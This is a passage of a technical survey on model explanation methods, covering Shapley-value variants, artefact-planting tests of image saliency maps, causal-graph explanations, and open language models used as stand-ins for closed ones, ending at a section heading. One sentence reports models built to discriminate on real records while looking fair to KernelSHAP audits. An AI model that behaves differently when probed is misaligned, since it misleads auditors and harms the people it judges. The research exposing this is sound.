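$$\phi_1 = \frac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2\,x_1$$

The ignored coin's credit is therefore proportional to its correlation with the coin the model uses. If the coins matched only 75% of the time, their correlation would be 0.5, and the ignored coin would get a credit of 0.125 when both landed heads.

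### What a surrogate learns from the same coins

Suppose an analyst fits the linear surrogate $h(x_1, x_2) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ to the outputs of *f*. The observed data contain only two kinds of toss, both heads and both tails, so the mean squared disagreement is

$$\tfrac12\,(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$$

The error is zero whenever the weights sum to 1, so (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (7, −6) all fit perfectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof involves the same kind of tie.

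Now suppose the analyst flips the two inputs independently and runs *f* on each result. All four combinations turn up equally often, and the mean squared disagreement becomes

$$\tfrac14\big[(w_1 - 1)^2 + w_2^2 + (w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

Only (1, 0) makes all three squares zero. Weights of (½, ½) now have an error of 0.125, and weights of (0, 1) an error of 0.5.

The two kinds of Shapley value match two of these surrogates when each weight is multiplied by the coin's distance from its average. Weights of (½, ½) give the conditional shares of 0.25 and 0.25, and weights of (1, 0) give the interventional shares of 0.5 and 0. Conditioning splits the credit equally between coins that are indistinguishable in the data, so the conditional shares don't show which coin matters.

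Babic and Cohen's claim that a surrogate carries no information about what caused the output therefore needs qualifying. It is right about a surrogate fitted to observed cases, which is all the parole clerk had. But LIME and interventional SHAP experiment on the model by setting its inputs and recording its output. The experiment may be small or badly designed, but its results depend on which inputs *f* uses. These results are about *f* alone, since, as Cheng and colleagues emphasize, a forecast of drownings can change without the number of drownings changing.

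### Inputs that never occur

The experiment can separate the coins' effects only by giving *f* one head and one tail, which never happens in a real toss. In the example, *f* is a known rule that works for any input. But a trained model's behaviour on combinations that never occur may be accidental, because nothing in the training data rewarded or penalized it.

Suppose training produced a function that returns the first coin, except that it returns 9 when the first coin is tails and the second is heads. It makes the same predictions as before on every real toss. But when only the second coin is known, the interventional version now averages 9 and 1 to get 5. With both coins heads, the shares become

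$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 5) = -1.75 \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(5 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 2.25$$

Someone reading these numbers would think that heads on the first coin had lowered the output. The numbers correctly describe the whole function, but they depend mostly on an input that *f* will never receive. The conditional shares are still 0.25 each.

Queries like this are unavoidable in real datasets when one feature is calculated from others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. A value for that feature copied from another case will almost always be the wrong product. The paper also describes how other researchers exploited this problem by building models that discriminated on a protected feature when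 given realistic records but behaved differently on the unrealistic records that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

The strange inputs still matter, because features that have always matched may later differ. If one of two identical sensors fails, the model will receive a combination of readings that was not in its training data, and its output will depend on which sensor it uses. The conditional shares don't show which one that is.

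### Janzing and colleagues' case for intervening

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined it with conditional averages. These are hard to compute, so their software approximated them by filling in missing features independently. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation is itself the right quantity. They wrote their paper partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

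Their argument separates a fact about a person from the number that goes into the model. Income and age may affect each other in the world in ways nobody understands. But an analyst can type any income into the model without changing the age entry, and the only causal knowledge needed is that the inputs determine the output. If the analyst sets the inputs in $S$ and leaves the others alone, the others keep their usual joint distribution, and the average output is

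$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

This is $v_{\text{int}}(S)$. Conditioning would also shift the other inputs towards values that usually occur with $x_S$, and the features in $S$ would get credit for the effects of those shifts.

Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed because it equates correlation with causation. He shows that, with two features, the conditional shares are the average of the shares obtained by assuming the first feature drives the second and those obtained by assuming the reverse. He considers the interventional version's strange inputs a practical problem that analysts can often at least partly fix, since it comes from sparse data and models that extrapolate badly.

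Rozenfeld's objection holds if someone reads a conditional share as a statement about cause. But a conditional share can also describe the information an input gives about the output. Someone who learns that the second coin landed heads knows that *f* will return 1, and would learn nothing more from the first coin. Treating the coins equally is correct for this purpose.

### Aas and colleagues' case for conditioning

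Aas and colleagues want $v(S)$ to be close to the prediction someone would expect if they knew only the features in $S$. Of all guesses based on those features, the conditional average has the smallest expected squared error. KernelSHAP's guess ignores any dependence between the known features and the missing ones, and Aas and colleagues warn that when features are strongly dependent, its explanations "might be very wrong".

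They tested this on simulated data for which they could calculate the conditional Shapley values. With three correlated features and a linear model, KernelSHAP was less accurate than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. For ten features with skewed distributions, its mean absolute error was 1.18, compared with 0.20 for their best method.

Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. For one customer, the same group of related features raised the predicted risk the most according to their method and lowered it the most according to KernelSHAP. A bank officer could draw opposite conclusions from the two explanations. Nobody knows the true conditional values for this customer, but the researchers trust their own answer because of the simulations.

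The simulations cannot settle which version to use, though, because their "true" values were conditional ones. KernelSHAP estimates a different quantity, so it was bound to do badly. Janzing and colleagues' tests cannot settle it either. They used linear models and took a feature's correct share to be its weight times the distance of its value from the average, which is exactly what the interventional version calculates. In 1,000 trials with three-input linear models on smartphone motion-sensor data, they found that the conditional version had larger errors.

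Jullum and Aas's research centre has continued to argue for conditioning. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) present *shapr*, software that estimates conditional values in many ways, and say that nearly all other packages compute only interventional values. They object that a model's output on implausible combinations of inputs "holds little practical relevance". This objection is reasonable if someone wants to describe predictions for the usual population. It is weaker if they want to know which input *f* uses, since testing implausible combinations may be the only way to find out.

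### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that conditional and interventional Shapley values each suit some purposes. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey records of 25,535 people. The records also contained body mass index (BMI), which the model did not use. When they included BMI among the features to explain, interventional values gave it no credit, but conditional values gave it some because it is correlated with the model's inputs. That credit reduced the relative importance of the other features.

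Chen and colleagues see a use for this when a bank removes a protected feature but its model relies on substitutes for it. Conditional values may then give the protected feature credit and so reveal the connection, but they would not show that the model used the feature. If someone explained COMPAS this way and included race among the features, race could receive credit even if the formula didn't contain it.

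To see which version would help a loan applicant more, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more than following the conditional one. This was almost inevitable, because moving a feature to its average in a logistic regression changes the log odds by exactly its interventional value. The test does show that some of the features ranked highly under conditioning barely affect the model. It doesn't show that a real applicant could make these changes, or that making them would leave her other features unchanged.

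Conditioning did better in their other test. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional values ranked more of the 40 true genes near the top, because they gave credit to genes that the regression had ignored. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes for further experiments, who wants to understand the disease rather than one particular regression. The top-ranked genes are still only candidates, since genes that are merely correlated with a true cause get credit too. Chen and colleagues also found that fitting a regression that shares weight among correlated genes spreads credit among them without conditioning.

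### Kumar and colleagues' objections to both

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values a catch-22. Interventional values depend on how the model extrapolates, while conditional values require the analyst to estimate relationships among the features that *f* may not contain. An exact calculation with $d$ features involves $2^d$ different distributions.

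Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose *f* returns 1 only if two independent fair coins, A and B, both land heads. When they do, each coin gets a value of 0.375. If we add a coin C that always matches B, the predictions stay the same, but A's value rises to 0.417, while B and C get 0.167 each, which together is less than B had alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B were a sensitive feature and C a harmless one that always matched it, two fairness audits of the same function could report different influence for B, depending on whether they included C.

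Nor do interventional values necessarily tell a person what to change. Kumar and colleagues give the example

$$f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$$

where $x$ is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0, and a person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, so the feature's share is 2. She might conclude that raising $x$ further would raise her score. But 2 is the maximum, and at $x = 2$ the score falls to 1.

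Combining features can also hide differences between them. If *f* multiplies two independent inputs that average zero, their shares are always equal. For inputs of 1 and 10, each gets 5. Yet raising the 1 to 2 doubles the output, while raising the 10 to 11 increases it by only a tenth. The equal shares correctly reflect that the product averages zero if either input is missing, but they don't measure the effect of a small change in either input.

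Kumar and colleagues reasonably conclude that Shapley values are not a general way to measure a feature's importance, but some of the faults they find matter more than others to someone who wants to know what caused a model's output. Only the interventional version guarantees that an input the model *f* never reads gets zero credit. An analyst who sees a nonzero share can look at the individual queries behind it and check whether the effect also appears on realistic inputs.

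### The dispute in 2026

Researchers still disagree about which version to prefer, but some now use the two to answer different questions. In their July 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional values for debugging and for learning how a model works, and conditional values for measuring how well a feature predicts the output in the observed population. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

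The credit each input gets depends on the starting point for the comparison. Suppose *f* multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the starting point is (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. If it is (1, 0), the second input gets all the credit, because only the second has changed. Both answers are right, but a reader needs to know the starting point to understand either one.

Sarpong and Commey also say that most attribution methods measure associations and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. This is true of causal claims about the world, but Janzing and colleagues' argument shows that an analyst who sets the model's inputs can make causal claims about the model without those assumptions.

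*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used SHAP tools intervene by default, although this can inflate the importance of correlated features. Some users may also prefer the simpler approach. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested several variants on analysts, who rated the one that draws each missing feature separately as the clearest. This variant ignores even the relationships among the missing features, so it produces more unrealistic combinations than ordinary interventional values do.

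In a November study of local surrogates, Burger measured how unrealistic such inputs can be. In a breast cancer dataset, radius and perimeter have a correlation of about 0.998. When Burger varied them with independent random noise, 66% of the results were unusually far from any real record, compared with 12% when the noise preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, the figure was about 7% either way.

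However, preserving correlations left the share of people with physically impossible values in the census data at 73%. If a person has no capital gain or loss, adding symmetrical, independent noise to both values makes at least one of them negative, and therefore impossible, three times out of four.

LIME's own sampler did much better, with only 0.2% of its variants physically impossible, but that test left out capital gains and losses. A separate check flagged 36% of LIME's variants as unusual, compared with 10% of real records. Burger also fitted surrogates to records resampled from the 150 real people most similar to the one being explained. These surrogates matched *f* on other real people more closely than LIME's did, with a mean squared disagreement of 0.006 instead of 0.017, and their most important feature differed from LIME's in 90% of cases. The two sampling methods differ in several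 ways, including how widely they spread their variants, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unrealistic inputs. It also doesn't show which surrogate gave the most weight to the right feature, because Burger measured how much the weights changed, not whether they were correct.

Burger advises analysts to choose the sample to suit the question, and accepts that studying hypothetical changes may require inputs unlike any real case. Resampling real people avoided every physical impossibility Burger tested for. But resampling real tosses of the two matching coins would produce only pairs of heads and pairs of tails, so the surrogate could again give all the credit to the coin that *f* ignores.

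## Image classifiers with known causes: tests of explanation methods

Burger could not check the feature weights because nobody knew which features the census model relied on. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a classifier to rely on a feature they chose, then checking whether explanations identify that feature. Images are convenient for this because anyone can add a mark to a picture and see how the classifier responds.

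In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods on image classifiers with known causes, using X-rays and photographs of dogs. They wanted to find out whether an explanation would alert, for example, an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag on the X-rays.

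### Planting a cause

They trained models on three sets of images: 12,282 X-rays of children's hands, labelled with one of five stages of development; 5,778 X-rays of knees, graded for arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. For each model, they added one of three artefacts to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag only on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. A network can then reduce its loss by relying on the tag instead of the bones.

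To check that a network had learned this shortcut, they took untagged images that it had placed in other classes, added the tag, and counted how many moved to the pre-puberty class:

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with tag}) = \text{pre-puberty} \;\big|\; f(x) \neq \text{pre-puberty}\big)$$

If 900 of 1,000 such images moved, the score would be 0.9. A model counted as "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for an artefact, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and class. A high score shows that the tag is a model-level cause, so an explanation of a spurious model that points to the tag is correct.

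### Maps that highlight the tag either way

Four of the methods produce a map of the pixels that matter most. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, and Guided Backprop discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network. None of these methods fits a surrogate, so the results apply to LIME only by analogy.

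A perfect map for a tag-reliant model would highlight only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared the real maps with this ideal using structural similarity, a score for how alike two images look. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. In the table, the first number in each pair is for models that relied on the tag. The second, which should be much lower, is for normal models given the same tagged images.

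| Images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.61 |
| Knees | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but often also when it didn't. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal models' maps matched the ideal better than the spurious models' maps did. Guided Backprop has the highest first number in every row, but also the highest second number. Earlier research found that methods of this type hardly depend on a network's later layers, so Guided Backprop may partly be tracing the many sharp edges in a printed tag.

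A highlighted tag is not always an error, because a normal model could have a score of up to 0.1, and the tag's pixels can shift a class score slightly without changing the predicted class. But someone who took the map to show the reason for the prediction would still wrongly blame the tag.

The blurred background was much harder to find. For models that relied on it, similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and datasets. Even a good map shows only where a network responds, so a person would still have to work out that the blur mattered rather than something else in the background.

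All of these comparisons use images that contain the artefact. The engineer might have only clean X-rays, or not think to examine a tagged one, so Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model on clean images. For hand X-rays, with the tag as the artefact, the similarity between the two models' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with Guided Backprop. The researchers conclude that the maps would not reveal the tag. The lower figures show that the maps differed, but the engineer has only one model, and its map of a clean image can't highlight a tag that isn't there. Maps from two normal models trained separately might also differ as much.

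### Concepts and training images

Other methods explain a model using concepts people can name. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) starts with pictures that contain a concept, such as a tag. It fits a linear classifier to separate the network's internal activity on these pictures from its activity on others. This classifier gives a direction that represents the concept. TCAV then tests whether moving the activity in that direction raises the score of a class.

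TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for them, but it was less effective for the blur. Unlike the maps, it didn't produce false alarms about normal models. But a person has to choose the concepts. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. They also tried finding concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but this isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

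They also tested a method that ranks the training images by how much each influenced the network's error on a new image. If the new image had a tag and the network relied on tags, more of the top-ranked training images had tags too. This helps someone who already suspects the tag. But people often judge such rankings by counting how many of the top images belong to the same class as the new one, and this count went up for the spurious models. All the tagged images came from one class, so a model that had learned the wrong thing could look better.

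This last method did use a surrogate, because influence is hard to calculate for a deep network. Adebayo and colleagues trained a logistic regression to imitate the network, and the two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87. They calculated influence on the regression, so the rankings describe which images influenced that model, although these rankings were similar to those from two other methods.

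### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

To find out what people would make of the explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some of them that the model might rely on spurious signals. These are the median answers:

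| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation helped people who had no warning, because a median rating of 3 is not a rejection. This seems slightly harsh, since unwarned people gave the spurious model a 4 when they saw no explanation and a 3 when they saw any of the three explanations, a difference the paper marks as statistically significant. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV also rated it a point below the normal model. The third explanation, training images, lowered the ratings of both models, so it may only have made people more doubtful. Still, a median of 3 would not stop many deployments, and only people who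 had both TCAV and a warning rated the spurious model lower than that.

### Testing an explanation on cancer slides

These experiments date from 2022 and cover only image networks. Adebayo and colleagues report that Bastings and colleagues had run a similar test on text and found that a method's success depended on the task and the planted signal. More recent work has also tested explanations written in words. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) examined a model that gives a risk score to small patches of tissue from colorectal cancer slides. Their explanation, based on an earlier analysis of the model, was that the score is higher for disorganized tumour tissue and for tumours invading fat, and lower for tissue that looks more normal and for organized groups of immune cells.

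This model had no planted cause, so the researchers looked for places on real slides where one kind of tissue changes to another. They moved the patch a little at a time to bring in more of a feature and watched how the score changed. When healthy glands entered the patch, the score rose, although the explanation implied that it would fall. The score also rose in their example with immune cells, although many other patches containing such cells had low scores. Fat mixed with tumour cells raised the score from 6 to 11, as the explanation predicted, and this result was highly consistent.

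The test isolates a cause less well than adding a tag does. As new tissue enters one side of the patch, tissue leaves the other, so a rise in the score might come from the loss of the old tissue.

Schirris and colleagues then measured how well the explanation predicted the model's scores on 132 patches. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, describe each patch and then use the description and the explanation to predict whether the score was high or low. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The full explanation reached 0.62, as did the much cruder explanation that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it. On the 29 patches with the most extreme scores, the full explanation reached 0.79 and the cruder one 0.77.

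Both explanations include the claim about immune cells that the moving patch had contradicted, so an explanation can predict the outputs fairly well even if one part of it is unreliable. The two explanations also nearly tie, as surrogates with equal fidelity do, though part of the problem may be GPT-4o's limited ability to read slides.

### Looking for causes without editing the image

Moving a patch works only where a slide contains the right mixture of tissue, and it is hard to lengthen a bird's bill in a photograph without changing anything else. Sani and colleagues propose a way to study such features from unedited images. For each image, they need the model's output, $\hat{Y}$, and a list of readable features, such as bill length and wing colour. They treat the output as another variable and try to learn a causal graph connecting it to the features.

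The list of features may leave something out. The pixels determine the output completely, so nothing can confound them, but a missing feature can confound the listed ones. Suppose a network identifies gulls by their feet, and feet are not on the list. Bill length will still be associated with the output, because a bird's species affects both its bill and its feet.

Sani and colleagues show that an omission like this can also distort Shapley values. Their example is a model with three features:

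$$\hat{Y} = \mu_0 Z_1Z_3 + \mu_1 Z_1 + \mu_2 Z_2$$

Suppose that each weight $\mu$ is 1, $Z_1$ and $Z_3$ average 0, their product averages 0.5, and both equal 1 in the image we want to explain. With all three features listed, the formula gives $Z_1$ a share of 1.25. If we leave out $Z_3$ and it keeps its value of 1, the share becomes 2. This is the correct effect of raising $Z_1$ from 0 to 1 in an image where $Z_3$ is 1, but a reader wouldn't know that it depends on $Z_3$.

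Their graphs use different edges for these possibilities:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $X \rightarrow \hat{Y}$ | The feature is a cause of the output |
| $X \leftrightarrow \hat{Y}$ | Neither causes the other, and something unlisted affects both |
| $X \circ\!\!\rightarrow \hat{Y}$ | Undecided: the feature causes the output, something unlisted affects both, or both are true |

### How the algorithm finds the edges

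FCI (Fast Causal Inference) builds the graph by testing which variables are independent of each other.

1. It joins every pair of variables with a line.
2. It tests whether each pair is independent, first across all the images, then among images that match on one other feature, then on two, and so on. If it finds independence, it removes the line and records which features the images had to match on.
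3. It looks for chains A – B – C in which no line joins A and C. If A and C were independent without matching on B, it draws arrowheads at B from both sides.
4. It retests the remaining pairs using wider sets of features, because hidden causes can make these necessary, and then redraws the arrowheads.
5. It uses logical rules to settle more of the line ends, and leaves a circle wherever it cannot decide.

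The third step is the most important. If B caused C, anything that caused B would normally be associated with C too. So if A is associated with B but not with C, B is probably not a cause of C. Sani and colleagues also tell the algorithm that the output can't cause any feature of the image.

### Bars, circles and rectangles

Sani and colleagues first tried this on 5,000 artificial images that could contain horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles affected the output. Rectangles did not, but they tended to appear with circles. The researchers then removed circles from the list of features and ran FCI on the other three shapes and the output.

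A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the algorithm can succeed. Suppose that circles, vertical bars and horizontal bars each appear in half the images, independently of one another. The model returns "yes" if an image has a circle or a vertical bar. A rectangle appears in 10% of images with neither a circle nor a horizontal bar, 50% of those with one of them, and 90% of those with both.

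The model then returns "yes" for 85% of images with a rectangle and 65% of images without one. A linear surrogate fitted to the three listed shapes would give the vertical bar a weight of 0.5, the rectangle 0.24 and the horizontal bar −0.10, although the model ignores two of these shapes.

FCI uses the horizontal bars to work out what is happening. They make rectangles more common, but the model returns "yes" for 75% of images whether or not they contain a horizontal bar. If rectangles caused the output, horizontal bars would normally be associated with it too. So the algorithm draws an arrowhead at the rectangle. Vertical bars are associated with the output but not with rectangles, which puts arrowheads at the output. The result is

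$$\text{horizontal} \;\circ\!\!\rightarrow\; \text{rectangle} \;\leftrightarrow\; \hat{Y} \;\leftarrow\!\!\circ\; \text{vertical}$$

Sani and colleagues' graph led to the same conclusions. It marked the rectangle as confounded and the vertical bar as a possible cause, and it ruled out the horizontal bar. It also indicated that an important cause was missing from the list, which a table of surrogate weights would not do.

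In the simplified version, the algorithm labels the rectangle correctly only because horizontal bars are on the list. Without them, it would find nothing that affects rectangles but not the output, and it would leave the rectangle's edge undecided. It leaves the vertical bar undecided even though the bar is a real cause, because an unlisted shape that affected both the bar and the output could produce the same pattern.

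### A model with readable weights

Controlling which shapes determine the training labels does not guarantee that a network will use those shapes. For the version of the paper that appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, Sani and colleagues built a model in two parts, with triangles among the shapes instead of rectangles. A neural network first detects each shape. It was right about triangles in 97.8% of test images and about the other shapes in at least 99.6%. A logistic regression then calculates the output:

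$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.825 + 1.560\,H + 1.279\,V + 0.090\,C + 0.074\,T$$

The letters stand for horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. If each is 1 when the shape is present and 0 otherwise, an image with none of these shapes gets a probability of 14%. A horizontal bar alone raises this to 43%, a vertical bar alone to 37%, and both bars together to 73%. A horizontal bar with a circle and a triangle raises it only to 47%.

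With a cut-off of 50%, the answer is "yes" when both bars are present and "no" otherwise. Circles and triangles have a small effect on the probability but never change the answer. An explanation that names them could be right about the probability and wrong about the answer, so the analyst has to decide which of the two to explain.

### Birds and chest X-rays

In an early version of their paper, Sani and colleagues also applied the method to photographs of birds that people had labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes. They combined these attributes into 26 features, such as size and bill shape, and grouped the species into nine types, including gulls, sparrows and woodpeckers. They kept 3,538 photographs and trained a network that was 86.57% accurate on 529 test images. They then resampled the data 40 times, ran FCI on each sample and counted how often each feature came out as a possible cause.

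Size was a possible cause in 82.5% of runs, bill length and bill shape in 62.5%, and eye colour in 57.5%. Sani and colleagues note that these are sensible features for telling birds apart. The other 22 features were each a possible cause in 52.5% of runs, or 21 out of 40. The most likely reason is that the algorithm marked nearly every feature as a possible cause in the same 21 runs. If so, the ranking depends on the other 19 runs, where size came up 12 times, bill length and bill shape four times each, and eye colour twice. The evidence would then be much stronger for size than for the other features, though even size is only a possible cause.

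The network's real reasons are unknown, so this explanation can't be checked against them. The features make sense to people who know birds, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the network relied on them, since the parole clerk's GED explanation also made sense.

The same study also included a chest X-ray classifier, where a causal graph has an advantage over a heat map. Pneumothorax (air around the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung) can affect the same part of the chest, so a map that highlights that area can't show which of them mattered. Likewise, a highlighted wing in a bird photo could mean that the network used the wing's shape or its pattern. A causal graph has a separate entry for each of these features. As with the birds, nobody knows the right graph for the X-ray classifier.

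### What the method needs

Someone has to label the features, and Sani and colleagues found no satisfactory way to automate this. The automatic methods they considered either produced features that people couldn't interpret or needed images whose objects were already labelled.

The independence tests also need a lot of data. In the bird experiment, FCI could compare photographs that matched on up to four features. Four features with five values each divide the photographs into as many as 625 groups, with fewer than six photographs per group on average. The test must then detect an association between another five-valued feature and nine types of bird, which is 45 combinations. With so little data, it will often miss a real association, and the algorithm will remove the line to a real cause. The strict significance threshold of 0.00001 makes this more likely.

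Even with unlimited data, the method relies on two assumptions. Under the Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect once we hold its direct causes fixed. Under faithfulness, the only independences in the data are those that the causal structure requires. Suppose a model returns "yes" when an image contains either a horizontal bar or a vertical bar but not both, and each bar appears independently in half the images. The model returns "yes" for half the images with a horizontal bar and half of those without, and likewise for vertical bars. FCI would remove the line between each bar and the model's answer in its second step and conclude that neither bar is a cause, even though adding or removing either bar would change the answer on every image.

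Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. Among images that match on one of them, the other gives no further information about the output, so FCI may remove the lines connecting both features to the output. FCI therefore couldn't have helped the parole clerk.

A correct graph may also leave a person's question unanswered. In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) consider a model that rates the attractiveness of a face in a photograph, and ask what rating it would have given if the person had smiled. Smiling may also make the cheekbones look higher, so the answer depends on whether the cheekbones change too. Hwang and colleagues say that existing image models can't be used to answer such questions about their outputs, even if the models are built around concepts that people understand.

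When someone can edit the image, a simple experiment may be more informative than a graph. Sani and colleagues describe how Winkler and colleagues tested a skin cancer classifier on the same images with and without violet highlighting, and found that the highlighting affected its diagnoses. In another case, users found that Google's image-labelling service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun" and a similar picture with a light-skinned hand "electronic device". When they recoloured the dark hand beige, the label changed to "monocular". This suggests that skin colour affected the label, but the edit was crude and may have changed other things in the picture.

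## Language models explained through stand-in models

Anyone who can query a language model can edit its input and see whether the answer changes. Examining what happens inside the model requires access to its parameters, which the companies behind the most widely used models keep private. Many researchers therefore study an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, and hope that their findings also hold for a closed one. Researchers with full access to a model often study a stand-in too, which they make by replacing some of the model's parts with components that are easier to interpret.

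### Comparing open and closed models

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tests when an open model can be used to explain a closed one. It compares eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The closed model is *f* and the open one is *h*. Nobody fitted *h* to *f*, so any resemblance comes from how the companies built them.

Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 passages, each with a true-or-false question. They recorded each model's answer as log-odds:

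$$s(x) = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false})$$

A positive score favours "true", and a larger one means more confidence. Some companies report these probabilities to users, so the score is available for some closed models. The study leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their probabilities aren't reported.

To find out which sentences mattered, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time and ran the model again. The effect of sentence $i$ is

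$$\Delta_i = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } i)$$

If deleting part of a text lowers a model's score from 4 to 1, the deletion effect is 3. Prediction fidelity is the $r^2$ (squared correlation) between two models' scores, and attribution fidelity is the $r^2$ between their deletion effects. Mechanistic fidelity compares internal signals, such as the attention weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of the text, and measuring it requires access to both models' parameters.

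| What the researchers compared on BoolQ | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| Two models' scores | 0.718 |
| Two models' deletion effects | 0.451 |
| Two open models' average attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
| An open model's average attention and another model's deletion effects | 0.002 |

Two open models usually attend to the same sentences, but attention hardly predicts how deleting a sentence affects the answer. This comparison slightly understates attention's predictive power, because attention is never negative, whereas a deletion can push the answer either way. Average attention explains about 20% of the variation in the size of the effects, regardless of direction. Some of that arises because models attend most to the question, and deleting the question has the largest effect. Among passage sentences alone, attention explains about 14%.

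A better internal signal was how far an open model's internal state moved when a passage sentence was deleted. That distance explained 42.5% of the variation in how much the deletions affected another model.

Random noise can't explain why attribution fidelity is so far below 1. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times and calculated that noise alone would still allow an $r^2$ of at least 0.913 for any pair. Some of the agreement between models has little to do with the passages, since deleting the question tends to move every model away from its answer. For questions where the models gave the same answers, the median fidelity among passage sentences was 0.404, and it fell to 0.017 when the researchers shuffled the effects among sentences in the same position. An open model therefore provides evidence about which sentences a closed model relies on, but it is often wrong.

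### How agreement on answers raises the score

The 0.718 figure is high partly because BoolQ mixes questions with different answers, so the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 may exaggerate how much more models agree on answers than on reasons.

Suppose two models' scores both average 3 on questions whose correct answer is "true" and −3 on questions whose correct answer is "false". Each model's scores vary around those averages with a variance of 1, independently of the other model's. Within either group of questions, the $r^2$ between the two models' scores is 0. If the groups are equally large and we combine them, each model's scores have a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, and their covariance is 9. The combined $r^2$ is $(9/10)^2 = 0.81$, although one model's score doesn't help predict the other's once we know the correct answer.

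Chlenski and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models. For GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, prediction fidelity was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two answer groups. Deletion effects are less affected by this problem because subtracting one score from another removes the group average.

The medians for all 55 pairs of models show how much the comparison depends on the choice of questions:

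| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap shrinks or disappears within one answer group, and it reverses among questions that both models get right. The models agree on every answer to those questions, so the only variation left is in confidence. Selecting only correct answers narrows the range of confidence, which tends to lower $r^2$. The reversal therefore doesn't mean that the models agree on reasons more than on answers.

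Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a stand-in. Pairs of models that ranked high on it nearly always ranked high on attribution fidelity too (rank correlation 0.94). But prediction fidelity doesn't indicate how far to trust the chosen model's explanations.

### Other tests and the limits of deleting text

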